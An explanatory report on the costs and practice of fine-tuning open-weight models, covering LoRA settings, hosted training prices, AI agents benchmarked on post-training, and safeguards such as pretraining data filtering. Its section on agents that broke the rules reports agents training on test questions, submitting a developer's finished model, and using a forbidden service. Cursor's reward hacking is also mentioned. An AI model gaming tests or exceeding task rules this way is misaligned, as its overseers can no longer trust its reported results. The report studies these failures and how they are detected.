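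The $2.75 million is the price of using a cluster for a period of time, including GPUs that weren't working on this model. The first nine and a half days of pretraining used only half of the cluster's GPUs. The figure leaves out salaries and the experiments on smaller models that the team used to work out its recipe. It also excludes a later run that continued the reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs, which adds $226,000. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, about level with the 80.8% of Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. On GPQA it scored 57.5%, compared with 67.3% for Qwen 3 32B.

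DeepSeek reported a lower cost for its much larger R1. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, it put the cost of turning its V3 model into R1 at $294,000, also at $2 per GPU-hour. V3 activates 37 billion parameters per token, so training it takes about as much compute per token as training Olmo. But DeepSeek counted the main training runs and the creation of fine-tuning data, while Olmo's nine days include SFT at four learning rates, evaluation and lost time. Neither figure includes the base model, which cost DeepSeek another $5.576 million.

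### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active per token. Cursor continued pretraining the model, mostly on code, added a short stage of SFT, and then used reinforcement learning in copies of its own product. Each attempt ran in a separate virtual machine that could include a browser, and the system could start more than 500 of these per second in each cluster.

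On CursorBench, a test Cursor made from its engineers' coding sessions, the score rose from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3% for Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, it rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% on that test in Cursor's software, but 73.0% when Moonshot tested it. Part of the improvement is therefore that Composer 2 works better with Cursor's tools.

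The training may also have added new ability. Cursor reports that the share of tasks solved in at least one of several attempts rose along with the average score. This counts against the view that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more likely, though the evidence comes from one company's results on its own tasks.

Cursor has disclosed its share of the compute used to build its Composer models, but not the total. The Indian Express quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, as saying that about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from the base model. (The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) misreports this as a quarter of the pretraining.) For Composer 2.5, which starts from the same checkpoint, Cursor puts its own share at 85%. By these figures, Cursor used about three times the base model's compute on Composer 2 and about 5.7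 times on Composer 2.5.

Estimating the cost in dollars requires guessing how many tokens Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi. If it used 15 trillion, the compute rule gives 2 million H100-hours for pretraining, or $4 million at $2 an hour. Cursor's own training would then have cost about $12 million for Composer 2 and $23 million for Composer 2.5. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the token count is a guess and Cursor used newer chips at lower precision.

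Composer 2.5 also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, and Cursor warns that this led to more reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task properly. Someone has to find and close these loopholes, and GPU-hours don't measure that work. Cursor has since started training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Once a company spends several times the base model's compute on modifying it, getting the base model for free saves only a small part of the total cost.

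### How far post-training moved Kimi K3

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes the newer model as a post-trained version of the older one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, measured these changes:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
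| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist knowledge) | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |

The largest gains came in tasks with many actions, where small improvements in the accuracy of each action compound. In the 50-action example, a model that gets 96% of actions right succeeds 13% of the time, and one that gets 99.2% right succeeds 67% of the time. Moonshot may therefore have made the model much more dependable without making it much more knowledgeable, which would fit the small gains in the last three rows.

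No training cost was published with the scores. Moonshot's prices show what it costs to use the model, but estimating the cost of the improvement requires the GPU-hours, the number and length of the attempts, the price of building the environments, and the failed runs. Without those details, outsiders also can't tell whether Moonshot used only post-training or added some continued pretraining, as Cursor did.

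### Spending and results

The table prices every GPU-hour at $2. At the October 2026 rate of $2.74 for an H100, the costs would be 37% higher.

| Project | What the cost covers | GPU-hours | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA, 400 examples | Data and final run | 37 | $75 | SWE-bench Verified: 24.4% → 33.5% |
| SERA, 16,000 examples | Data and final run | 1,490 | $2,987 | SWE-bench Verified: 24.4% → 46.6% |
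| SkyRL-Agent | Reinforcement learning | 4,601 | $9,202 | SWE-bench Verified: 24.4% → 39.4% |
| DeepSWE | Reinforcement learning | 9,180 | $18,360 | SWE-bench Verified: 24.4% → 42.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Post-training, with repeated runs and evaluation | 334,000 | $670,000 | AIME 2024: 80.6% |
| INTELLECT-3 | Post-training and experiments | up to 740,000 | up to $1.5 million | AIME 2025: 88.0% (Z.ai's version: 82.0%) |
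| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | The same, plus pretraining | 1.5 million | $3.0 million | AIME 2024: 80.6% |
| Composer 2 | Continued pretraining and post-training | 6 million (rough guess) | $12 million (rough guess) | CursorBench: 36.0% → 61.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Further post-training | unpublished | unpublished | Terminal-Bench 4.0: 13% → 67% |

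## What skill, tools and hardware does fine-tuning require?

Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters takes one consumer graphics card or costs about a dollar at a hosted service, and published guides now give most of the settings. Preparing the examples and checking whether the model has improved take more skill and far more time than running the training. The largest open-weight models are much harder to handle. For example, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 H100 GPUs.

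Most projects are far smaller than Cursor's. Suppose an engineer at a software company wants a model that drafts replies to support emails in the company's style. She has 2,000 past emails with good replies. An email and its reply average 500 tokens together, 200 of them in the reply, so three passes through the data come to 3 million tokens.

### Choosing a model and preparing the data

She must first choose between a base model and a finished assistant. According to Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, which covers its hosted fine-tuning service Tinker, base models suit research and people who want to do all the post-training themselves. For a specific task, the company recommends a hybrid model, which can answer with or without reasoning first. Unsloth, which makes free fine-tuning software, tells beginners to start with a small assistant such as Llama 3.1 8B. The advice about size is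 still sound, but that model dates from 2024. She picks Qwen3-8B, a hybrid. An expert would test two or three candidates on some of the emails before training, because a model that can't follow the emails will probably still struggle after training on 2,000 examples.

She can copy the file format from any published dataset, but the content needs editing. Old replies contain customers' names, prices that have since changed and answers that were wrong at the time. Training on outdated prices teaches the model to state them, so current facts belong in the prompt. At two minutes a pair, checking all 2,000 takes 67 hours and costs $4,000 at the $60 an hour assumed earlier.

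She should also set aside about 200 emails for testing before she trains. The usual mistake is to split the emails at random when many are near-copies, such as twenty customers' reports of the same outage. Near-copies then end up in both the training and test sets, which inflates the model's score. An expert who sees a surprisingly high score looks for duplicates first, or tests only on emails sent after a certain date.

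### The chat template

An assistant takes a conversation as input in a fixed layout, called its chat template, which uses special markers to show where each turn begins and ends. Developers publish the template with the model, and most fine-tuning software applies it automatically, so a beginner rarely has to write one.

Errors here are hard to spot because training still runs normally. If she uses another model's template, the model spends part of its training learning unfamiliar markers. If the marker that ends a reply isn't among the tokens scored in training, the model may not learn to stop, and may go on to write the customer's next email. With a hybrid model, she also has to decide how to represent missing reasoning. Qwen's usual format for this did so much damage in the chemistry experiments by Twist and colleagues.

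Before training, an expert converts a few processed examples back into text and checks which tokens count towards the loss. The expert also checks the first loss value. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives about 0.69 per token as typical for language-model datasets. Loss varies with the data and the model, but a run that starts at 4 probably has a formatting error.

### Settings that now transfer between projects

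Choosing the settings for LoRA used to involve a lot of guesswork. *LoRA Without Regret*, by Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, compares LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full training on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using a range of learning rates for each. LoRA learned as much from each example as full training did if it was applied to all the layers and had enough parameters for the amount of data.

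The learning rate is the most important setting. In tests on 14 models, the best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full training. If a published recipe for full training uses 0.00001, a reasonable starting rate for LoRA is therefore about 0.0001. For runs of under about 100 steps, the company suggests a factor of 15, based on anecdotal evidence. LoRA starts with the matrix B at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown, and a short run spends much of its time in this slow phase. Nobody has explained why the usual factor is about 10. The researchers' theoretical estimate of the factor is the model's width divided by 64, which would be 64 for a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers.

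According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, people often keep the learning rate from full training when they switch to LoRA and then conclude that LoRA works poorly. That rate is too low for LoRA, so the loss barely falls and the model's answers hardly change. If the rate is too high, the loss jumps around or the answers become repetitive. An expert compares several rates on held-out examples.

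The learning rate hardly depends on the rank, because the software scales the added matrices:

W + (α/r) × BA,

where r is the rank and α is a constant, usually 32. Between rank 4 and rank 512, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two. The engineer can therefore choose the rank separately, and Thinking Machines offers a very rough rule for supervised fine-tuning (SFT): the adapter should have at least as many parameters as there are answer tokens in the data. For Llama 3.1 8B, each unit of rank adds about 2.7 million parameters, so Tinker's default rank of 32 gives about 88 million. Her 2,000 replies contain 400,000 tokens, and even rank 1 would do.

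By the same rule, the 14 billion tokens used to train OpenThinker3-7B would need a rank of about 5,000. The weight matrices of an 8-billion-parameter Llama are mostly 4,096 numbers wide, so full training makes more sense for a dataset of that size. An adapter that is too small keeps learning, but it learns less from each further example. Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity, and rank 1 matched full training in the company's maths experiments.

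Three other settings are easy to get wrong:

- **Layers.** Many older recipes add LoRA only to the attention layers. An attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than one with 240 million in the MLP layers, which sit between the attention steps and hold most of a model's parameters.
- **Batch size**, the number of examples per update. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full training, and a higher rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so 32 is a reasonable start.
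- **Passes through the data.** Unsloth's *LoRA Hyperparameters Guide* (2025) recommends one to three. With more, the model tends to memorise its examples and do worse on new ones.

Thinking Machines sells a service that offers only LoRA, so it has a financial interest in these results. But mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports the same tenfold higher learning rate for Qwen3-4B on a small dataset, though somewhat lower rates worked best at low ranks. A bigger limitation is that the SFT experiments measured loss, and a model with an equally low loss may still write worse replies.

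### Testing and serving

Training software plots the loss automatically, and a beginner may mistake a falling curve for proof that the model is improving. The loss on held-out emails is more useful because it starts to rise when the model is memorising. It can also mislead, since LIMA's answers kept improving after its held-out loss had begun to rise.

So the engineer has to compare replies from the original and trained models. She gives both the same prompt, including a few example replies, and has a colleague choose the better reply without knowing which model wrote it. At two minutes per pair, 200 comparisons take nearly seven hours. An expert also includes some requests unrelated to support, to see whether training has made the model worse at other tasks, and checks facts separately from tone, since a reply can match the house style and still promise a refund that the company doesn't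 give.

At rank 32, the finished adapter file is about 175 megabytes. One server can hold a single copy of the model and many such adapters, so another department's version adds little to the hardware cost. Problems at this stage usually come from differences between training and use, such as a different system prompt or template, or weights rounded to a different precision. For example, SERA's coding agent tried to call a tool that existed only in its training setup. An expert therefore repeats the tests on the running service.

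### What the tools hide

TRL, a library from the company Hugging Face, provides ready-made training programs for SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. The user writes a short Python script that names the model, the data and the settings. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide with the same title as the research, explains how to reproduce the research results in TRL.

Unsloth works with TRL and replaces the slowest calculations with hand-written GPU code. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, this code adds no approximation error and runs on Linux, Windows and the online notebook services Colab and Kaggle. Unsloth's *LoRA fine-tuning Hyperparameters Guide* says LoRA can match full training with a quarter of the memory.

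Axolotl and LLaMA-Factory need even less programming. An Axolotl user describes the whole run in one configuration file, which makes it easy to repeat a colleague's run exactly. LLaMA-Factory adds a web page with menus for the model, the dataset and the method. With either tool, a user can train a model without seeing a processed example, and so may not notice a wrong template until the model is in use.

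Users of these four programs must manage their own hardware, while hosted services manage it for them. According to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, Tinker users write the training loop on an ordinary computer, and the service handles scheduling, GPU allocation and crash recovery. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* divides the work in the same way, and the company also sells managed jobs for SFT and preference training to customers who don't want to write a loop. Users of either company's service still have to judge the quality of their training examples.

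### What hosted training costs

Tinker charges by the token. These are its training prices in November 2026, with the cost of the engineer's 3 million tokens:

| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Price per million tokens | Cost of the support project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $0.44 | $1.32 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion (3 billion) | $1.18 | $3.53 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | $1.46 | $4.39 |
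| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | $4.10 | $12.31 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion (17 billion) | $6.60 | $19.80 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | $32.00 | $96.00 |

Thinking Machines says it prices mixture-of-experts models by their active parameters, but its prices match those parameter counts only loosely. Qwen3.5-9B costs more than three times as much to train as Qwen3-8B, which is nearly the same size. The Kimi price is for a version that accepts up to 256,000 tokens at once, and the company charges more to train models with such high limits.

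For reinforcement learning, Tinker also charges $0.60 per million tokens that Qwen3-8B generates. Sixteen attempts at each of 1,000 problems, at 4,000 tokens per attempt, produce 64 million tokens, which cost $38 to generate and $28 to train on. The same job would cost around $25 in rented H100 time, by the earlier estimate.

Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, calculates that training an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA on a rented A100 costs about 9 cents per million tokens, roughly a fifth of Tinker's price. He works for Beam, which rents out GPUs, but his figure for training speed, 14 million tokens an hour, agrees with the compute rule. He says renting is cheaper than Tinker if the card is busy at least 40% to 50% of the time. His own prices imply a break-even point of about 20%, since a card that is busy a fifth of the time costs about as much per token as Tinker does.

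For the engineer, the difference is about a dollar, which is less than the cost of an hour spent installing software. Huynh describes a published project that made four passes over 7,244 examples and used about $25 of Tinker credit, including failed runs. New users get $150 of free credit.

The larger risk is that the provider withdraws the model. In June 2026, Tinker retired all its Llama models, and Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* advises customers not to depend on any particular model. Users can export their adapters and run them elsewhere, but an adapter fits only the model it was trained on. When the engineer moves to a newer model, she has to train a new adapter and can reuse only her examples and tests.

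### Memory, from one card to a cluster

At the 16 bytes per parameter given earlier, full training of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 128 gigabytes. LoRA keeps the frozen weights at 2 bytes each, which makes 16 gigabytes. A variant called QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits, or half a byte. For Llama 3.1 8B, the sum is roughly:

- weights: 8 billion × 0.5 bytes = 4 GB
- parts of the model that the software usually leaves at 16 bits: another 1.6 GB
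- adapter at rank 32, with its gradients and running averages: 88 million × 16 bytes = 1.4 GB
- intermediate results for one example of 2,000 tokens: about 2 GB

The total is 9 gigabytes, which fits easily on a consumer card with 16 or 24 gigabytes. Machine Learning Plus, a tutorial site, says that the 15-gigabyte card in Google Colab's free tier is enough for models of 7 billion parameters. Unsloth names too large a batch as a common cause of running out of memory and suggests processing one to three examples at a time. The software can add up the gradients from several of these small groups before it updates the adapter, so the engineer can still have an effective batch of 32.

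| Model size | Weights at 4 bits | Weights at 16 bits | Full training | Smallest practical hardware for QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 16 GB | 128 GB | One 12 to 16 GB card |
| 27 billion | 14 GB | 54 GB | 432 GB | One 24 GB card, with short examples |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 140 GB | 1,120 GB | One H100 (80 GB) |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | 5,600 GB | 44,800 GB | A cluster |

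Only 104 billion of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are active for each token, but all of them have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. Moonshot already publishes the weights in a 4-bit format, according to its model card, so QLoRA's main memory saving, which comes from compressing weights to 4 bits, isn't available. The files come to about 1.56 terabytes, including scaling factors and some parts kept at higher precision. Just loading them takes the memory of 20 H100s, and training all the parameters would take 560.

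According to the vLLM project's guide, running Kimi K3 takes at least eight GB300s, newer chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, and serving real traffic takes several machines. Training needs more memory still, for the adapter and the intermediate results. Renting three machines with eight H100s each would cost about $66 an hour, which isn't prohibitive for a company, but someone has to keep the 24 GPUs working together. Tinker's $96 looks cheap by comparison. As an opinion piece in Mint points out, publishing the weights of such a model doesn't give most people the means to use it.

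### Which barrier do practitioners name first?

There is little evidence on this. Kulp (2026) interviewed several executives for *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, an article in the trade publication IT Brew. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the software company Tanium, pointed to the number of early decisions involved, such as which model to use, how to host it and what to use it for. Kulp adds that companies need rigorous evaluation and possibly fine-tuning, and that setting up an open model can be expensive even if it saves money later.

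Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that open models mainly interest regulated industries, which want to keep data on their own machines, and companies with enough traffic to care about the cost of each request. Companies with that much traffic already have data from their users, so a shortage of examples may be less of a problem for them than for a new company.

These interviews suggest that lack of knowledge is the biggest obstacle, followed closely by evaluation. But they are about adopting open models, and fine-tuning is only a small part of that. A journalist chose the executives, and none of them ranked data, evaluation, money and knowledge against each other. The support project suggests that data and evaluation are the bigger obstacles, since reading emails cost $4,000 and training cost $1.32. But its costs can't show why other companies never start, because a company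 that doesn't know which model to choose won't reach the stage of reading 2,000 emails.

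## Can AI agents do the fine-tuning instead of experts?

A company that doesn't know how to fine-tune a model can now give much of the work to an AI agent. For about $50, an agent can find data, train a small model and raise its score on a chosen test without help. But in tests from the first half of 2026, the models that agents trained mostly scored far below the assistants that developers had made from the same base models, and some agents cheated.

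### Ten hours on one GPU

For each task, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a base model, a test to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one H100. The agents received no training data or starter code, but they had a script that scores a model on the test and could run it as often as they liked. Each agent had 28 tasks, which paired four base models with seven tests. The models come from the Qwen3, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 families and have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

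In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma 3 4B on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The agent found a dataset online, wrote a training program and added a filter to remove the test's problems from the data. It then started training with two passes through 203,000 examples, but the run timed out after nearly six hours with 38% done. An experienced engineer would have noticed within minutes that the run needed almost 15 hours at that speed. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and reached 28.7%. A last run on 30,000 examples brought the score to 37.3%, from zero at the start.

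All the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and spent their effort revising data and settings. Only agents based on Claude models used reinforcement learning, always after SFT, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in a third of its tasks. Many agents stopped long before the ten-hour limit.

Ten hours on an H100 cost $27 at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, and all 28 tasks cost up to $770. Rank and colleagues put the additional cost of the agent's tokens at $600 to $750 for Claude Opus 4.6 and under $35 for GPT-5.2, apparently for all 28 tasks. Including compute and tokens, one task therefore costs roughly $50 with Opus 4.6 and $29 with GPT-5.2, less than the $60 assumed earlier for an hour of a specialist's time.

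### How much of the gain is formatting?

The best agent in the March 2026 paper, Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained base models averaged 7.5%, and the developers' own assistants 51.1%. These are weighted averages, in which each test has the weight

w = 1 / (score of the developers' assistants − score of the base models),

scaled so that the weights add up to 1. This makes the overall score depend on how much of the gap between base model and assistant the agent closes on each test, with all seven gaps counting equally. Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap on average.

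Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ANDES*, list later results for Opus 4.7 and for GLM-4.7, a weaker model that used their data tool, which is described below. All scores in the table are percentages:

| Test | Base models | Base models, examples in prompt | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GLM-4.7 with ANDES | Developers' assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 29.2 |
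| School maths (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 59.0 | 72.0 | 87.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 27.5 | 27.1 | 36.2 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 42.1 | 48.7 | 71.5 |
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 76.8 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 24.2 | 25.7 | 70.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 16.5 | 31.5 | 43.3 |
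| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 33.4 | 51.1 |

A prompt with a few examples, without any training, raised the base models' average to 18.1%. Apart from function calling, the models Opus 4.6 trained did slightly better than the prompted ones on two tests and worse on four. The comparison isn't exact, because only the trained models had to use the chat template. Still, outside function calling, ten hours of an agent's work seems to have achieved about as much as a few minutes of writing a prompt.

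Correct formatting alone can greatly raise a model's score on GPQA, where each question has four options and random guessing scores 25%. The base models score only 8.5% because they often don't answer in the required form. A model that learned only to name one of the four letters would close about 60% of the gap. Rank and colleagues expect that training in formatting and following instructions could raise an agent's average to around 30%, and that going much higher will probably require distillation or reinforcement learning.

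Opus 4.7 beat the few-example prompt on every test except health advice. The agents have improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged only 9.9%. According to the PostTrainBench changelog, Opus 4.7 took first place in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 joined the leaderboard five days later. Agents based on newer models probably score higher.

Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable. In March 2026, the team reran some tasks for five agents because the agents had edited the chat template, and it plans harder versions with newer base models and different tests. A higher score on a later version could therefore reflect easier tasks or different rules. Measuring whether agents are catching up requires comparing their scores with those of the developers' assistants on the same version.

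### Beating the developer on one test

On a few tasks, the agent's model beat the developer's assistant. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. On the same test, an agent brought SmolLM3 to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's own version, which had been trained for tool use. An agent also got Gemma 3 4B to 33% on GPQA, compared with 31% for Google's version, but the test has 448 questions, so a two-point difference is well within chance, especially when the higher score is the best of many runs.

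The function-calling results are more convincing but hard to repeat. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% on that test across all four base models, partly because runs that broke the rules received the base model's score.

Winning on one test doesn't make a model a better assistant. Each developer's assistant took all seven tests with the same weights, while each agent produced 28 separate models and used each for a single test. Google's Gemma also has to hold a conversation, write in many languages and refuse dangerous requests. The agent could ignore those requirements, and the benchmark doesn't measure which abilities its model lost in training. In the chemistry experiments by Twist and colleagues, narrow training lowered a model's maths score by 55 points, and a similar loss here would not affect the result.

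Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page says the average score reflects "broad post-training competence". That fairly describes the agent, which has to handle several kinds of task, but not any model it trains. A narrow model may be what a company needs if it has one narrow task, such as turning customers' requests into database queries.

### Agents that broke the rules

Rank and colleagues told the agents not to train on the test data or start from a finished assistant, but some trained on test questions anyway, sometimes lightly disguised as new examples. One submitted a developer's finished assistant after its own attempts failed. Another used a paid service to generate training data, hours after noting that this was forbidden. Rank and colleagues think the rule was no longer in the text the agent could see.

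A second AI agent, based on GPT-5.1 Codex, inspects the code from every run. If it finds cheating, the run gets the base model's score. In the later part of the study, this judge flagged 23 violations by five agents, including 12 in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and had no violations. The judge can also miss cheating or flag honest runs.

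If an agent trains a model on the test questions, the model can get an excellent score and still be no better at the job. A company that uses an agent can guard against this by keeping a second set of test cases where the agent can't read them, and scoring the finished model on those.

### Giving the agent better tools

The same model can do much better with different software around it. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a program that lets it run commands, but 7.7% in an open-source alternative. Several groups have since built such software specifically for training.

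In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) noticed that agents make some of the same mistakes as human beginners, such as using the wrong chat template. They gave agents fixed procedures for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log. For example, the agent has to do a small trial run before a large one, and write down what it will try next and what would count as success. On an H20, a slower chip than the H100, these procedures raised GPT-5.4's average score from 23.2% to 26.9% and that of the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 12.1% to 19.6%.

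DeepSeek's gain of over seven points is fairly convincing. GPT-5.4's is less so, because its average varied by about 2.4 points between repeated runs in the original study. It also scored only 20.2% in that study without special tools on the faster chip, so other differences between the two studies matter nearly as much as the new procedures.

In tests on Qwen3-4B, the result was 32.6% with all the procedures, 26.7% with none, and 20.2% with only the training procedure removed. Since removing one procedure was worse than removing all of them, either the procedures depend on one another or single results are very noisy. Even with all the procedures, only 7 of 111 trained versions led to an improvement that the agent kept.

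The changes that helped most often brought the training data closer to the test, by matching its subject, prompts or answer format. After each evaluation, the agent must also review 15 test questions with their answers and identify what went wrong, and it can then create examples aimed at those weaknesses. Yu and colleagues have the agent check its data for leaked test questions. But Rank and colleagues also found data designed around individual test failures and classed it as contamination, so part of the gain may come from a practice close to what the original rules forbid.

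ANDES, by Zhao and colleagues, takes over the work of collecting data:

1. The agent works out which abilities the test requires and asks for a number of examples of each.
2. The tool picks situations from a collection of more than 1,000, which it extends when it has used a topic too often.
3. Language models write a question and answer for each situation, then criticise and revise the answer. The tool discards answers that would take too much repair.
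4. The tool reports how repetitive the examples are, and the agent adjusts its next request.

On its own, GLM-4.7 averaged 7.5%, the same as the untrained models. With ANDES it reached 33.4%, nearly five points more than Opus 4.7, and closed 59% of the gap to the developers' assistants. Good data thus made up for a weaker agent, which fits the earlier finding that preparing examples is most of the work in a small project. But ANDES amounts to distillation, so part of the lead over Opus 4.7 comes from the models that write and revise the examples. The $50 estimate doesn't include paying for their output.

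Even with this help, the average score on competition maths was 3.9%, lower than with a few examples in the prompt. Long reasoning is evidently difficult to teach to such small models in ten hours. Earlier experiments with Qwen models also suggest this, since a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained far less from the same worked solutions than an 8-billion-parameter one.

The newest system of this kind, *TrainExplorer* (2026), includes planning, data preparation and evaluation in its ten hours. The paper compares it with AutoTrainess, ANDES and an agent that rereads the code, logs and scores from its earlier attempts before proposing another.

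### What these tests leave out

The benchmark has no score for a human engineer given the same GPU and ten hours. The developers' assistants are a poor substitute for that comparison, because their post-training took teams of specialists and often thousands of GPU-hours. An agent that scores 28.6% is well behind those teams, but it might already do better than the support company's engineer would on her first attempt.

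All the models are also small enough to train on one GPU. Larger models need many GPUs working together, and Prime Intellect and the Olmo team lost time to slow software and crashes when training that way. Lambert (2026) argues in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes. An agent that knows how to train a model would still need those resources. A failed attempt costs $27 on one H100 but could cost thousands of dollars on a cluster, which would make it too expensive to test 111 versions to find seven improvements.

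Every task names a test and supplies a script to score it, but few companies start with either. The software company in the earlier example wanted replies in its own style, and an agent can't measure its progress until someone has decided what a good reply is. The agents may do much worse without a test, since so many of their gains came from matching one. An agent could ask another model to grade the replies, but that model can favour style over accuracy, as GPT-4o did when it preferred the LIMA-trained model to one that solved three times as many maths problems.

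An agent could read the 2,000 support emails for a few dollars, compared with $4,000 for a person. It would find customers' names and near-copies fairly easily. But the company would have to tell it which prices have changed and which old answers were wrong, and someone there would still have to check a sample of the new replies.

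## What can developers still control after release?

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't stop other people, or their AI agents, from training it further. With few resources, they can undo behaviour that the developer added late in training, including refusals of dangerous requests. Developers can make some knowledge harder to add by leaving it out of pretraining, but they can refuse a change outright only if they keep the weights private.

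The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall published weights. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users from getting it, but copies survive elsewhere.

Only one group has to pay for a change to a released model, because others can use the result. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, explains that once a skilled team publishes its modified version, people who have never trained a model can download it (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Making a change ten times as expensive may therefore deter an engineer who needs it for one project, but it does much less to deter a well-funded group that shares its work.

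### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a subject is harder to teach to a model that has never learned it. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some, they first removed text about dual-use biology, which has both medical and harmful uses, from the training data. They measured the effect with questions about related but fairly harmless facts, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

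The filter used a list of key terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strict version removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the final stage. A milder version kept flagged documents in the final stage if a small classifier labeled them harmless, so it removed only 5.0% of that stage's documents.

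O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering used less than 1% as many FLOPs as training, but it took a larger share of GPU time. The filtering ran for a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which would cost $7,900 at the October 2026 price. By the compute rule, pretraining one of the models takes about 15,800 H100-hours, so filtering took nearly a fifth as many. The GPUs probably sat idle for much of that time, since matching keywords needs only ordinary processors. A developer can also train many models on the same filtered text.

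It was difficult to measure what the models knew, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard set of four-option questions. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder test, the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no loss. But the filter also removed many harmless documents, and these scores cover only abilities unrelated to the filtered subject, so a university that wants a biology tutor would need to run its own biology tests.

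The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Defences added after pretraining had withstood less than a tenth as much training. Ordinary training on unrelated text also quickly weakened those defences, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

This is still not much training in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for very little extra money. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good text to train on. The research dataset they used, together with its tests, had cost over $200,000 to make, and they think collecting suitable text could cost tens of thousands of dollars. This fits the earlier finding that preparing text accounts for nearly all the cost of adding knowledge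 to a model. But nobody has measured how much text, or what quality of text, it would take to restore a dangerous ability.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. A defence added after pretraining did better on this test, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination held up when the model was both trained further and given documents in its prompt.

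It is unclear how much this weakness matters. Someone who already has the right document could read it without a model, so the model may add little. But experts usually find and use documents better than novices, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be less helpful even with a search engine. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

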